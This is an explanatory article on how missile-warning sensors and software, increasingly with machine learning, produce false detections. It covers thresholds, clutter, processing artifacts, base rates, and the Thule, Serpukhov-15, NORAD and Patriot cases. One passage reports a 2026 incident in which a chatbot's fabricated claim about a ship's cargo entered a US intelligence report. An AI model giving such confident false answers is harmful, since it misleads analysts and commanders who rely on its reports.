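# False detections produced by machine-learning processing in missile-warning systems

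## How missile-warning systems detect launches, and how false detections arise

A missile-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and crews that reports missile launches early enough for a government to act. The satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of rocket exhaust. Ground-based radars detect the missile some minutes later, when it has climbed above their horizon. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War, mainly to warn of nuclear attack, and China now also operates infrared satellites and large warning radars.

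Missile-warning crews see the output of software that processes infrared or radar data, rather than the missiles themselves. This software can produce a false detection, which is a report that a target is present when there is none, even when the sensor works and nobody interferes with it. A false detection becomes a false warning if it passes the rest of the processing and crews report it to commanders as a possible attack. In the best-known alarm of this sort, in 1983, a Soviet system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

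Crews have little time to catch such a mistake. An enemy missile takes between eight and 35 minutes to arrive, depending on its trajectory, according to an article in War on the Rocks, and the crew that first handles the warning gets only a small part of that time. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional sergeant, in a scene built from open sources, whose training allows him less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning.

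Official documents describe the chain from sensor to commander reasonably well. Its settings, such as the exact thresholds, are secret, so any example of how they work has to use invented numbers.

### From plume to report

When a missile launches, its engine emits a plume of hot gas that shines in the infrared. A telescope on a satellite focuses this light onto a focal plane array, a chip divided into pixels that turns infrared light into electrical signals, which form an image. Most of the older US warning satellites, including those of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), are in geosynchronous orbit about 22,000 miles up, where they match the Earth's rotation and watch the same region continuously. The newest ones, which the Pentagon's Space Development Agency is buying in large numbers, fly in low orbit.

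According to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, a processor on board each new satellite is to pick out detections from the raw images in a series of steps. It then joins detections into tracks, each representing the path of one supposed object. A track gives a position, a motion across the field of view and a brightness. The satellite sends the track to the ground in a standard message. Ground software relays it to military and intelligence users, and also combines two-dimensional tracks from several satellites, which view the object from different angles, into a three-dimensional path.

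The processor follows steps common in infrared detection. A distant missile plume covers only one or a few pixels, and the Earth behind it is bright and uneven, so the software first estimates the background, often from earlier images of the same scene, and subtracts it. It then reports a detection in each pixel where the remaining signal exceeds a threshold. The software links detections that line up from one image to the next into a track, then classifies the track as a missile of some type, an aircraft, or something of no interest.

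A warning radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes instead of heat. The delay and direction of an echo give the object's position. After the receiver, the steps and possible mistakes are much the same as for a heat sensor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collates data from both kinds of sensor to give the President and military leaders an assessment of whether an attack is under way.

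Crews are involved before anything reaches that level. Their procedures are partly public because US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, released a redacted copy of its 2011 instruction on missile warning in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, analyzes it point by point (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation) and cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides the work into detection, which is finding a launch against background noise; discrimination, which is separating launches that threaten US interests from those that do not; and notification, which is sending the result to command centers by computer or voice.

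Hayes quotes wording that allows "the sensor system and or operator" to release a notification. In peacetime, the units that warn regional commanders use a "two action release", in which the operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before the message goes out. In a crisis, the site commander may drop the second action. A Missile Warning Center then determines whether the data are real or false. If the report was false, the unit that sent it cancels it by data message and again by voice.

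Most traditional warning software follows rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning replaces some of those rules with a model trained on examples. Such a model could be used at nearly every step after the detector. It could clean or sharpen the image, estimate the background, score patches of pixels by how closely they resemble a plume, sort the tracks, or merge data from several sensors.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes an American project for sorting tracks. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Planners seem most interested, however, in sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect AI-driven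 fusion in strategic warning, with the aim of reducing false positives and confirming threats faster. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was seeking software to fuse video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified reports within five seconds, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The unit wanted "confidence-scored alerts" that could go to an analyst or straight into automated workflows. Researchers in China with links to the military have also published fusion methods that use machine learning to combine measurements from many sensors, according to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

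Plans, solicitations and journal articles do not establish that machine-learning software already makes decisions in any nuclear warning system. Agahi describes the existing US systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the data. But those operators may be losing direct access to sensor data. The sergeant in the story by Falcone and colleagues used to check each warning against his sensor's raw output, until a modernization with machine-learning tools left him unable to see it. On-board processing of the kind GAO describes could also reduce access, even without machine learning, because the standard message carries a track and anyone who wants the image behind it has to get it another way.

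A false detection can arise in this chain in four ways. Random noise can cross the threshold, software or a person can misread a real object, the processing can create an artifact, or a fault or false data can enter after the sensor. These causes need different remedies, since a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

### Random noise and the threshold

Even when a detector faces a perfectly uniform scene, its readings fluctuate. Engineers often model the fluctuations with the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and express a threshold in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical size of a fluctuation. The false-alarm rate from noise alone is then

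false detections per hour = pixels × images per hour × Q(k)

where k is the threshold in standard deviations and Q(k) is the chance that a Gaussian fluctuation exceeds it. Take a sensor with one million pixels that records one image a second. That makes 3.6 billion pixel readings an hour. Q(5) is about 2.9 in ten million, which looks negligible, and yet it yields about 1,030 false detections an hour. Q(6) is just under one in a billion and yields about 3.6.

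A higher threshold also makes the system miss real targets. Suppose a faint plume raises its pixel's reading by six standard deviations on average. Noise pushes the reading up in some images and down in others, so the plume crosses a threshold of five standard deviations in most images but a threshold of six in only half.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Chance per pixel reading | False detections per hour | Share of images in which the faint plume is detected |
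|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 114,000 | 98% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1,030 | 84% |
| 6 | 1 in 1.0 billion | 3.6 | 50% |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.005 (one in nine days) | 16% |

No row of the table is free of errors, which is presumably why the 2011 instruction states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The instruction describes the balance between performing a warning role and producing such reports as adjustable, and where to set it is a matter of policy. Hayes points out that regional commanders, who face short-range missiles with short flight times, follow a doctrine of "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false event reports. Strategic warning, on which a nuclear decision might rest, has to be unambiguous. Both kinds of warning use the same SBIRS satellites and ground station.

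Requiring detections to form a track partly resolves this dilemma. A moving missile appears in successive images along a smooth path, while noise can appear anywhere. Suppose the software accepts a second detection only if it falls within a five-by-five-pixel window, called a gate, around the object's predicted position. At a threshold of five standard deviations, the chance that noise produces a detection in the gate in the next image is 25 times 2.9 in ten million, or about seven in a million. This reduces the 1,030 false detections an hour to one false pair every five or six days. If the software also requires a third detection in the gate in the following image, noise produces a false track about once in 2,000 years.

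Designers can use some of this gain to increase sensitivity. If they lower the threshold to four standard deviations and require four consecutive detections, the same sensor produces a false track from noise about once in two years, compared with once in nine days for single detections at seven standard deviations. It detects the faint plume in all four images 91 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a single detection at the higher threshold. Requiring four detections adds a few seconds' delay. Richter and Tom mention an openly published Chinese study from 2021 that takes a similar approach, combining several scans within a prediction gate to reduce false alarms.

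These calculations assume that the noise is Gaussian and that each reading is independent of the last. Real detectors can violate both assumptions. A charged particle that strikes the array can leave a spike far larger than Gaussian noise would be expected to produce, and a defective pixel may flare in the same spot in image after image. Defective pixels are the greater problem because the track test is designed to pick out repeated signals.

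### Real objects that look like launches

Many things besides missiles are bright in the infrared. Warning sensors commonly observe narrow bands in which the hot water vapor and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust emit strongly, while the same gases in the air absorb much of the glow from the ground. This absorption removes much of the background, but not sunlight reflected by high clouds, because the clouds may be above most of the moisture that would have absorbed it. Large fires, the Moon at the edge of the field of view, and sunlight glancing off water or ice can also produce strong signals. Engineers call these signals clutter, meaning real signals from sources that are not targets.

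The 2011 instruction lists the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites as the background against which crews must pick out a launch. It also covers aircraft afterburners, whose heat the sensors can pick up. Richter and Tom cite two works by Chinese military researchers: a 2019 study of the radiation from objects in space that cause false alarms in infrared warning satellites, and a 2020 review of ways to suppress such alarms.

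Raising the detection threshold does little to prevent false detections from sunlit clouds, because a sunlit cloud can be far brighter than a distant plume. Requiring a track helps against clutter that flashes once, but it is weaker against glare that drifts as the satellite and the Sun change position, because the drift may be smooth enough to resemble a missile's flight. A system can distinguish such glare from a missile by checking whether the brightness changes as it does when an engine burns, whether the object accelerates as a missile would, and whether there is anything at that location that could launch one.

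Learned software is attractive for this step because it can weigh many such features together, but its weakness is its training data. Falcone and colleagues argue that because launches are rare, developers will have to rely on simulated data, and the quality of a simulation depends on the intelligence about the foreign missiles in it. In their example, a model overtrained on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify data from a new North Korean one. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Backgrounds can also differ from those in the training data. A model trained on few images of winter clouds under a low Sun will have had little chance to learn to ignore them.

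The detection of a space rocket or a test missile is correct, but crews may make an error of discrimination by mistaking a harmless launch for a threatening one. For US and Canadian launches, the instruction relies on advance notice and sorts the launches by how likely the sensors are to detect them.

### Artifacts of the processing

An artifact is a feature that processing introduces into data and that corresponds to nothing in the scene. Background subtraction, which is meant to remove false detections, can produce artifacts even without machine learning.

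On a sunny day, a satellite might measure 200 units over the sea and 300 over the land along a coastline. In the reference image, the shore runs exactly along the border between two columns of pixels, so each pixel contains only land or only sea. Before the next image, the satellite's pointing shifts by half a pixel toward the land. The pixels in the last column of sea now cover half sea and half land, so their value is 250. The software subtracts the reference value of 200 and is left with 50, although nothing on the ground has changed.

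If the noise in the subtracted image is 2 units, this residue is 25 standard deviations above zero. Raising the threshold from five standard deviations to six, which removed nearly all the noise detections described above, does not remove it. The residue is roughly the brightness step times the shift in pixels, so a shift of only a tenth of a pixel still leaves 10 units, or five standard deviations. In a real telescope, blur spreads the edge over neighboring pixels and lowers the peak somewhat.

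A long shoreline is easy to recognize because hundreds of pixels light up at once in the shape of a coast. A small island or the bright edge of a single cloud is harder to recognize, since its residue may be as compact as a plume. Pointing errors can also persist or drift slowly over many images, so the residue reappears in nearly the same place. The figure of one false track in 2,000 years does not apply to this recurring residue, because that figure came from multiplying independent probabilities. GAO lists separating targets from clutter among the challenges of low orbit, because the satellite moves so fast relative to the ground. The software has to realign a constantly changing scene before it can subtract anything.

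Fusion, the combining of data from several sensors, can also create false detections. A single infrared sensor measures an object's direction but not its distance, so the ground software locates the object where the lines of sight from two satellites cross. If two objects are in view, each satellite supplies two lines, and the software must pair the lines that point to the same object. If it pairs them wrongly, the lines can still cross or nearly cross in some geometries, producing a false object even though both sensors measured correctly.

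### Faults and false data after the sensor

Some false warnings don't come from sensor measurements. In 1980, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, displayed missiles that no sensor had recorded. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent integrated circuit and "faulty message design", according to the AI Incident Database. The duty officers recognized the data as false and confirmed this within two or three minutes. Better detectors, thresholds or track filters could not have prevented the alarm, because the false data entered the system after those stages.

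The 2011 instruction includes several safeguards against smaller errors of this kind. During a drill, crews must begin a voice report by saying "exercise" three times. When a message arrives by two communication paths, computers delete the duplicate. The instruction also defines a "double release", in which one unit reports a single real missile under two track numbers, which could lead a commander to count two missiles. If a system fault keeps producing false reports, the unit can stop transmitting until the fault is fixed.

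Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings and alert operators when a warning stems from faulty equipment. This would work better for a faulty sensor than for a faulty computer later in the processing chain, whose output need not resemble sensor readings.

An adversary could also try to deceive a sensor or plant false data. This is a separate security problem, and all four causes can arise without an adversary.

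### Hallucinations and ghosts

Public discussion often confuses false detections in missile-warning systems with chatbot errors. Chatbots use language models, which generate text by computing which words are likely to come next. The result can be fluent but false, which is usually called hallucination. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed a serious case from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the claim came from a chatbot's answer to an analyst's question about the ship's manifest. Officials discovered this before the military acted on the claim.

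No missile-warning sensor was involved in that incident, so there was no threshold to adjust or track to check, and a remedy would have to address sources and the verification of text. Yet the same word is also applied to missile warning. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, relays the warning that an AI system processing early-warning data could "hallucinate" an attack. In imaging, hallucination has a narrower meaning: a realistic but false structure that a learned image-processing method adds to its output. A network that sharpens infrared images could add such an artifact. A network that scores a real hot cloud as a missile misclassifies a real signal, which is not hallucination in either sense.

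"Ghost in the machine" is an even looser, informal label for false detections in missile warning, with no agreed technical definition and no known originator in this sense. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase in 1949 to ridicule the idea that the mind inhabits the body as a separate thing. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* adapts the phrase in its headline but covers a much wider subject, the spread of AI through nuclear command and through plans to stop missiles before launch. Radar engineers use "ghost" on its own as a technical term for a false target that arises when an echo takes an indirect path or when software pairs measurements wrongly, as with the crossing lines of sight described above.

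If the longer phrase is to be precise, it best fits cases where the sensor is working properly but the display shows an object that exists only in the processing. The Soviet alarm of 1983 fits poorly because the sunlight that caused it was real. The phrase also misleadingly suggests that the computer has a will, when subtracting two misaligned images is enough to produce a false object.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

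The false-alarm rate tells a crew how often false detections occur. A crew with an alarm on the screen needs something else, the chance that this particular alarm is real, and that depends heavily on the base rate: how often real launches occur among all the events that the system examines. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

P(launch given alarm) = P(alarm given launch) × P(launch) ÷ [P(alarm given launch) × P(launch) + P(alarm given no launch) × P(no launch)]

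A hypothetical system examines one million hot spots a year, of which ten are launches. It raises an alarm for 99 percent of the launches and 0.1 percent of everything else. Over the year, it will raise about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is just under 1 percent, even though both error rates are low.

Better detection would barely raise the 1 percent chance that an alarm is real. Even if the system caught every launch, there would be about 1,000 false alarms alongside the ten true ones. For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, designers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless events, which is roughly the base rate. Alternatively, they could add a second check. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, an alarm confirmed by both would have about a 91 percent chance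 of being real. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the US practice of having two kinds of sensor, usually infrared and radar, confirm an attack.

Base rates also affect how far anyone can trust a confidence score like the one the Defense Innovation Unit wants on its alerts. Suppose developers test the imagined system on recordings in which one event in ten is a launch, because a realistic mix would contain hardly any launches to learn from. With the same error rates, 99 percent of the alarms on that set are real. A developer who tuned the scores there could in good faith attach "99 percent" to an alarm that would be real one time in a hundred in service. A score's calibration, meaning how closely the stated confidence matches how often it is right, holds only for the mix of events used to establish it.

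Falcone and colleagues observe that a warning system will almost always report, correctly, that no attack is in progress, which can persuade operators and leaders that it is more accurate than it is. They connect this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the imagined system, a program that labeled all one million events "no launch" would be right 99.999 percent of the time but would miss all ten launches.

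## Thule in 1960 and Serpukhov-15 in 1983, when real signals were reported as missiles

Conventional software produced false warnings long before anyone considered using machine learning for missile warning. On October 5, 1960, a US radar at Thule, in Greenland, received echoes from the Moon, and the warning system classified them as a possible missile attack. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite detected sunlight reflected by high clouds, and computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, reported five American missiles. Both sensors recorded real signals, and the error arose in the processing.

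Declassified US histories cover the Thule alarm, but only briefly. Most of what outsiders know about the Serpukhov-15 alarm comes from interviews that Soviet officers gave years later. Retellings of both alarms also include details that the better sources do not confirm.

### Echoes from the Moon

Thule was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the US Air Force built to detect Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. Its search radars swept two flat, fan-shaped beams across the northern sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees, according to Ray's Air Force study, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Computers were to use an object's position, course and speed to work out its trajectory and predict where it would land, to within about 300 miles.

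The site had been in service for less than a week when the alarm came. The best official account is a single paragraph in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once top-secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for the Pentagon in 1975. It reports that Moon echoes appeared in one of the fans and were mistaken for a potential missile threat. But the system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. An investigation later confirmed that the echoes came from the Moon.

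The Moon is about 384,400 kilometers away, more than 80 times the search radar's estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles (4,630 kilometers). Wainstein and colleagues do not explain how the system could mistake it for a missile. The likely reason is range ambiguity, which affects any radar that sends out identical pulses at regular intervals. Nothing in an echo identifies the pulse that caused it. If the echo returns after later pulses have left, a simple receiver times it from the latest pulse and assigns a range that is too short:

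apparent range = true range − n × (c × T ÷ 2)

where c is the speed of light, T is the time between pulses, and n is the number of later pulses that left before the echo returned.

Suppose the radar sends 30 pulses a second. This rate is invented but reasonable, because the 33 milliseconds between pulses give an echo from 4,630 kilometers, which takes 31 milliseconds, time to return. At this rate, c × T ÷ 2 is 5,000 kilometers. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and the radar sends 76 more pulses in that time. The receiver therefore places the Moon at 384,400 − 76 × 5,000 = 4,400 kilometers, inside the region where the radar searches for missiles.

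A higher detection threshold would not have helped. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object at the Moon's distance returns an echo almost 60 million times weaker than the same object would at 4,400 kilometers. But the Moon is so large that it reflects radio waves like a target of several hundred billion square meters, while a warhead reflects them like a target of perhaps one square meter. On these rough figures, the Moon's echo would still be about 10,000 times stronger than the warhead's. The problem was also new. Six months after the alarm, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, DDR&E (1961), noted that a radar echo from the Moon had been considered remarkable a few years earlier, but that high-powered transmitters had now made such echoes "numerous and powerful".

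The radar's two fans may explain why the system predicted no impact points. At Thule's latitude, the Moon climbs by at most about 3.5 degrees an hour, so it would need an hour to move from the lower fan to the upper one, while a missile would take roughly a minute. With echoes in only one fan, the computer had little data for calculating a trajectory. If this explanation is right, the two-fan design helped to expose the error, although nobody seems to have planned it to guard against echoes from the Moon.

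Thule did not yet have a second type of radar that, according to Ray, could follow individual objects and was meant partly to reduce false alarms. Its construction began only in October 1960 and ended the following July. The Air Force's 1957 requirement for the network also called for it to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that no one had considered the problem of the Moon during the design.

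The remedy was better gating, which filters out unwanted echoes. Wright reports that scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks. The Moon is easy to exclude because astronomers can calculate its position years ahead. Varying the pulse rate is another remedy for range ambiguity in general. If the imagined radar switches from 30 pulses a second to 31, the Moon's apparent range jumps from 4,400 kilometers to about 2,140, while a real missile's range barely changes.

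Many retellings include a figure for the system's confidence. Wright states that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". The official history gives no such figure, and its account of echoes without impact points fits poorly with a massive attack. If the system did produce the number, the system could only have compared a missile with the other explanations its designers had thought of. Such a score may correctly rule out noise and meteors and still be useless when the cause is something the designers had not considered.

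Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* goes further, reporting dozens of inbound missiles and NORAD at its maximum alert level. This is hard to reconcile with Wainstein and colleagues, in whose account both commands treated the alarm as false. Wright acknowledges that accounts differ, some describing a calm check and others a "sense of panic". Some also mention that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack implausible. He was there for a session of the United Nations, but the official history does not attribute any part of the decision to his visit.

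### Sunlight on high clouds

The Soviet satellite system, Oko ("eye"), was designed to avoid false detections from the ground. US warning satellites looked down on the Earth's surface. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Oko's satellites watched the American missile fields at a glancing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disk. A missile that had risen five or ten miles would then stand out against the black of space, and the long path through the air would weaken light from low clouds or snow.

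The Soviet Union got this view by using Molniya orbits, long ellipses that pass close to the Earth over the Southern Hemisphere and reach almost a tenth of the way to the Moon over the Northern Hemisphere. Satellites move slowly at the far end of such an orbit, so each satellite could watch the missile fields for hours at a time.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, just after the autumn equinox, it was afternoon over the American missile fields. The Sun, a satellite and the fields lined up in a way that maximized the sunlight reflected from high clouds toward the satellite. The clouds were above most of the moisture, so the air absorbed less of the reflected light than usual along its long path to the satellite. Reflection also tends to be strongest at glancing angles, so the satellite's viewing angle, which suppressed ordinary clutter, probably made this reflection stronger.

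The computers first reported one missile launch and later four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled a red screen showing the word "launch". He said in later interviews that the system had given the alert its highest reliability rating. The evidence for that rating is his recollection, and how the software calculated it is unknown.

Petrov judged the alarm false, and his best-known reason was that the system had reported so few missiles. Soviet officers had told him repeatedly that an American first strike would be massive, and Forden quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the system, which had gone on combat duty only the year before, and he had no confirmation from ground radar.

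A report of only five missiles can be strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose an officer considers an attack and a fault equally likely before seeing the count. If one attack in a hundred would begin with five or fewer missiles, while half of all faults would produce a count that low, the count alone lowers the chance of an attack from 50 percent to about 2 percent. But this reasoning relies on a theory of how the enemy would behave and doesn't check whether missiles are in flight. It would fail if the enemy chose a small opening strike, or if a fault showed a large one. Forden warns that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake.

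The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence in the first minutes, because radar detects a missile later than a satellite does. Wainstein and colleagues put the American warning time for a missile flying over the Pole at 15 minutes from radar and perhaps 27 from satellites, a gap of about 12 minutes. Soviet radars faced similar geometry, so until that gap had passed they would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. Petrov had to decide within that time, although radar was the best check available to him.

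Sources disagree about what Petrov did next. In Forden's account, he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. But General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defense units and later made the incident public, was reportedly the first to hear Petrov's report of it. Both accounts could be true if Petrov reported a malfunction rather than an attack. The popular claim that he alone prevented a war is also uncertain. Forden suggests that the high command might not have wanted to start one based on data from such a new system.

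The lasting correction was to add a second viewing angle. A cloud reflects a bright beam of sunlight in a narrow range of directions, while a missile plume shines in all directions. A satellite in geostationary orbit, above the equator, could therefore see a real plume without seeing the same reflection. Forden writes that the Soviet Union "apparently" launched a new fleet into this orbit for that reason. The alarm may have added urgency, but it can't have started the program, because the first Oko satellite in such an orbit went up in 1975 and the government ordered the next generation in 1979. Both views are also infrared, so the second angle doesn't provide dual phenomenology, which requires different kinds of sensors.

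### NORAD's errors after the sensors

In the NORAD alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, by contrast, the false data entered the system after the sensors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, also shows how often crews had to evaluate doubtful signals. From January 1979 through June 1980, in addition to 3,703 routine conferences, command posts held 147 on detections that might threaten North America. Only four of these led to a threat assessment conference, the next level, which brought in more senior officers.

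Two of those four conferences began with real objects. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a launch and an impact point. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be on a path that could end in the United States. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and on June 3, 1980, concerned missiles that no sensor had detected.

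On November 9, 1979, test data entered the live warning computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), based on declassified documents, reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. It rejects the common story that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and its commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

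Officers at the command posts checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites. Neither showed an attack, and the officers canceled the alert within minutes, Forden writes. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. By design, officers could consult the sensors and their crews separately from the faulty computer, so the check worked. But NORAD lacked a more basic safeguard, a separate computer for tests. It had asked for one, but the request failed for lack of funds, the National Security Archive found. After the alarm, the military installed an off-site test facility for $16 million.

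The June 1980 alarms began in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. NORAD continuously transmitted test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed circuit replaced some zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

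Hart and Goldwater identify three reasons why officers rejected the data. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence expected in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The system was designed to allow the first check, with the satellites and the main submarine-missile radar sending their data directly to all four command posts. The other two reasons depended on officers noticing that the displays made no sense, and would not have applied if a fault had shown every post the same plausible attack.

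Procedures had made the alarm worse because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts. The military changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the officer compared NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of its line tests. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short code calculated from a message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch means the message changed in transit.

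Official judgments of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater said the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false warnings of this period. Accounts of the response on June 6, when the fault recurred during testing, also conflict. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that afternoon or evening, puts the response below that level.

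Sources also disagree about when Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. phone call saying that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive, following a memoir by Robert Gates, places the call in November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on June 3, 1980. The June date fits the hour better, since the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m.

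GAO distinguished the November and June failures, which were preventable, from erroneous launch reports by sensors, which could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Engineers can separate test computers from live ones or check a message for corruption without predicting everything a sensor might encounter, but they would have to predict all of it to prevent another Thule or Serpukhov-15.

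### What training data would have contained

A learned model might have performed no better at Thule. The radar had been in service for only a few days, and the Moon does not rise that far north for part of each month, so recorded data would have contained few or no Moon echoes. Simulated data might have followed the Air Force's list of known nuisances, which included meteors but not the Moon. A model whose only labels were missiles and those nuisances would have mislabeled the Moon echoes, possibly with a high score.

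At Serpukhov-15, about a year of operational data would have covered at most one autumn equinox. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. Training data from that year would have included many sunlit clouds, but perhaps none this bright from this angle, which would be a case of distribution shift. Engineers could have added examples after the alarm, just as they could add a filter or a second satellite.

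The June 1980 fault occurred after the warning computers had finished their analysis. A model analyzing the sensor data would therefore have correctly detected no missiles, even as the other command posts received false numbers. A separate model monitoring the displays might have flagged the random changes as abnormal, as the officers did.

The November 1979 data would have been more dangerous for a learned model because it would have resembled the model's training data. Developers would have to train the model on simulated attacks, and the false data was itself a simulated attack. A model trained on similar exercises could have classified it as a real attack with high confidence. A realistic attack pattern could still produce a false warning, so the officers had to check the satellites and radars to find out where the data had come from.

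## Patriot in 2003, when operators acted on false missile tracks

In all the false warnings described so far, officers rejected the computer's report before anyone fired a weapon. During the Iraq war of 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defense system twice fired on false reports. On March 23, they shot down a British Tornado bomber that the software had classified as a missile. On April 2, they shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter after the software reported a ballistic missile that was not there. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew.

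Patriot is a mobile system that finds aircraft and short-range missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It is not part of any nuclear warning system, so its radar errors are only a loose guide to those of a warning satellite. But its crews had a task similar to that of missile-warning crews, accepting or rejecting a computer's classification within a minute or so, and several official investigations examined how they did it.

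### Fixed rules and two firing modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the tracks. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In 2003, the software compared each track with fixed criteria that engineers had programmed, and it used no machine learning.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. But Patriot watches lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous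 situations unreliably.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Attitudes changed after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in that mode during the 1991 Gulf War. By 2003, Patriot's main task was stopping ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, it had no general air-defense role but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

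### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet at 2:48 a.m. local time, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest official account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

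The radar had correctly detected and tracked a real object, but the software misclassified it. The software recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

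The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. An IFF interrogation of the track produced no reply. The lack of a reply was already one of the criteria the software had used to classify the track, so it was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

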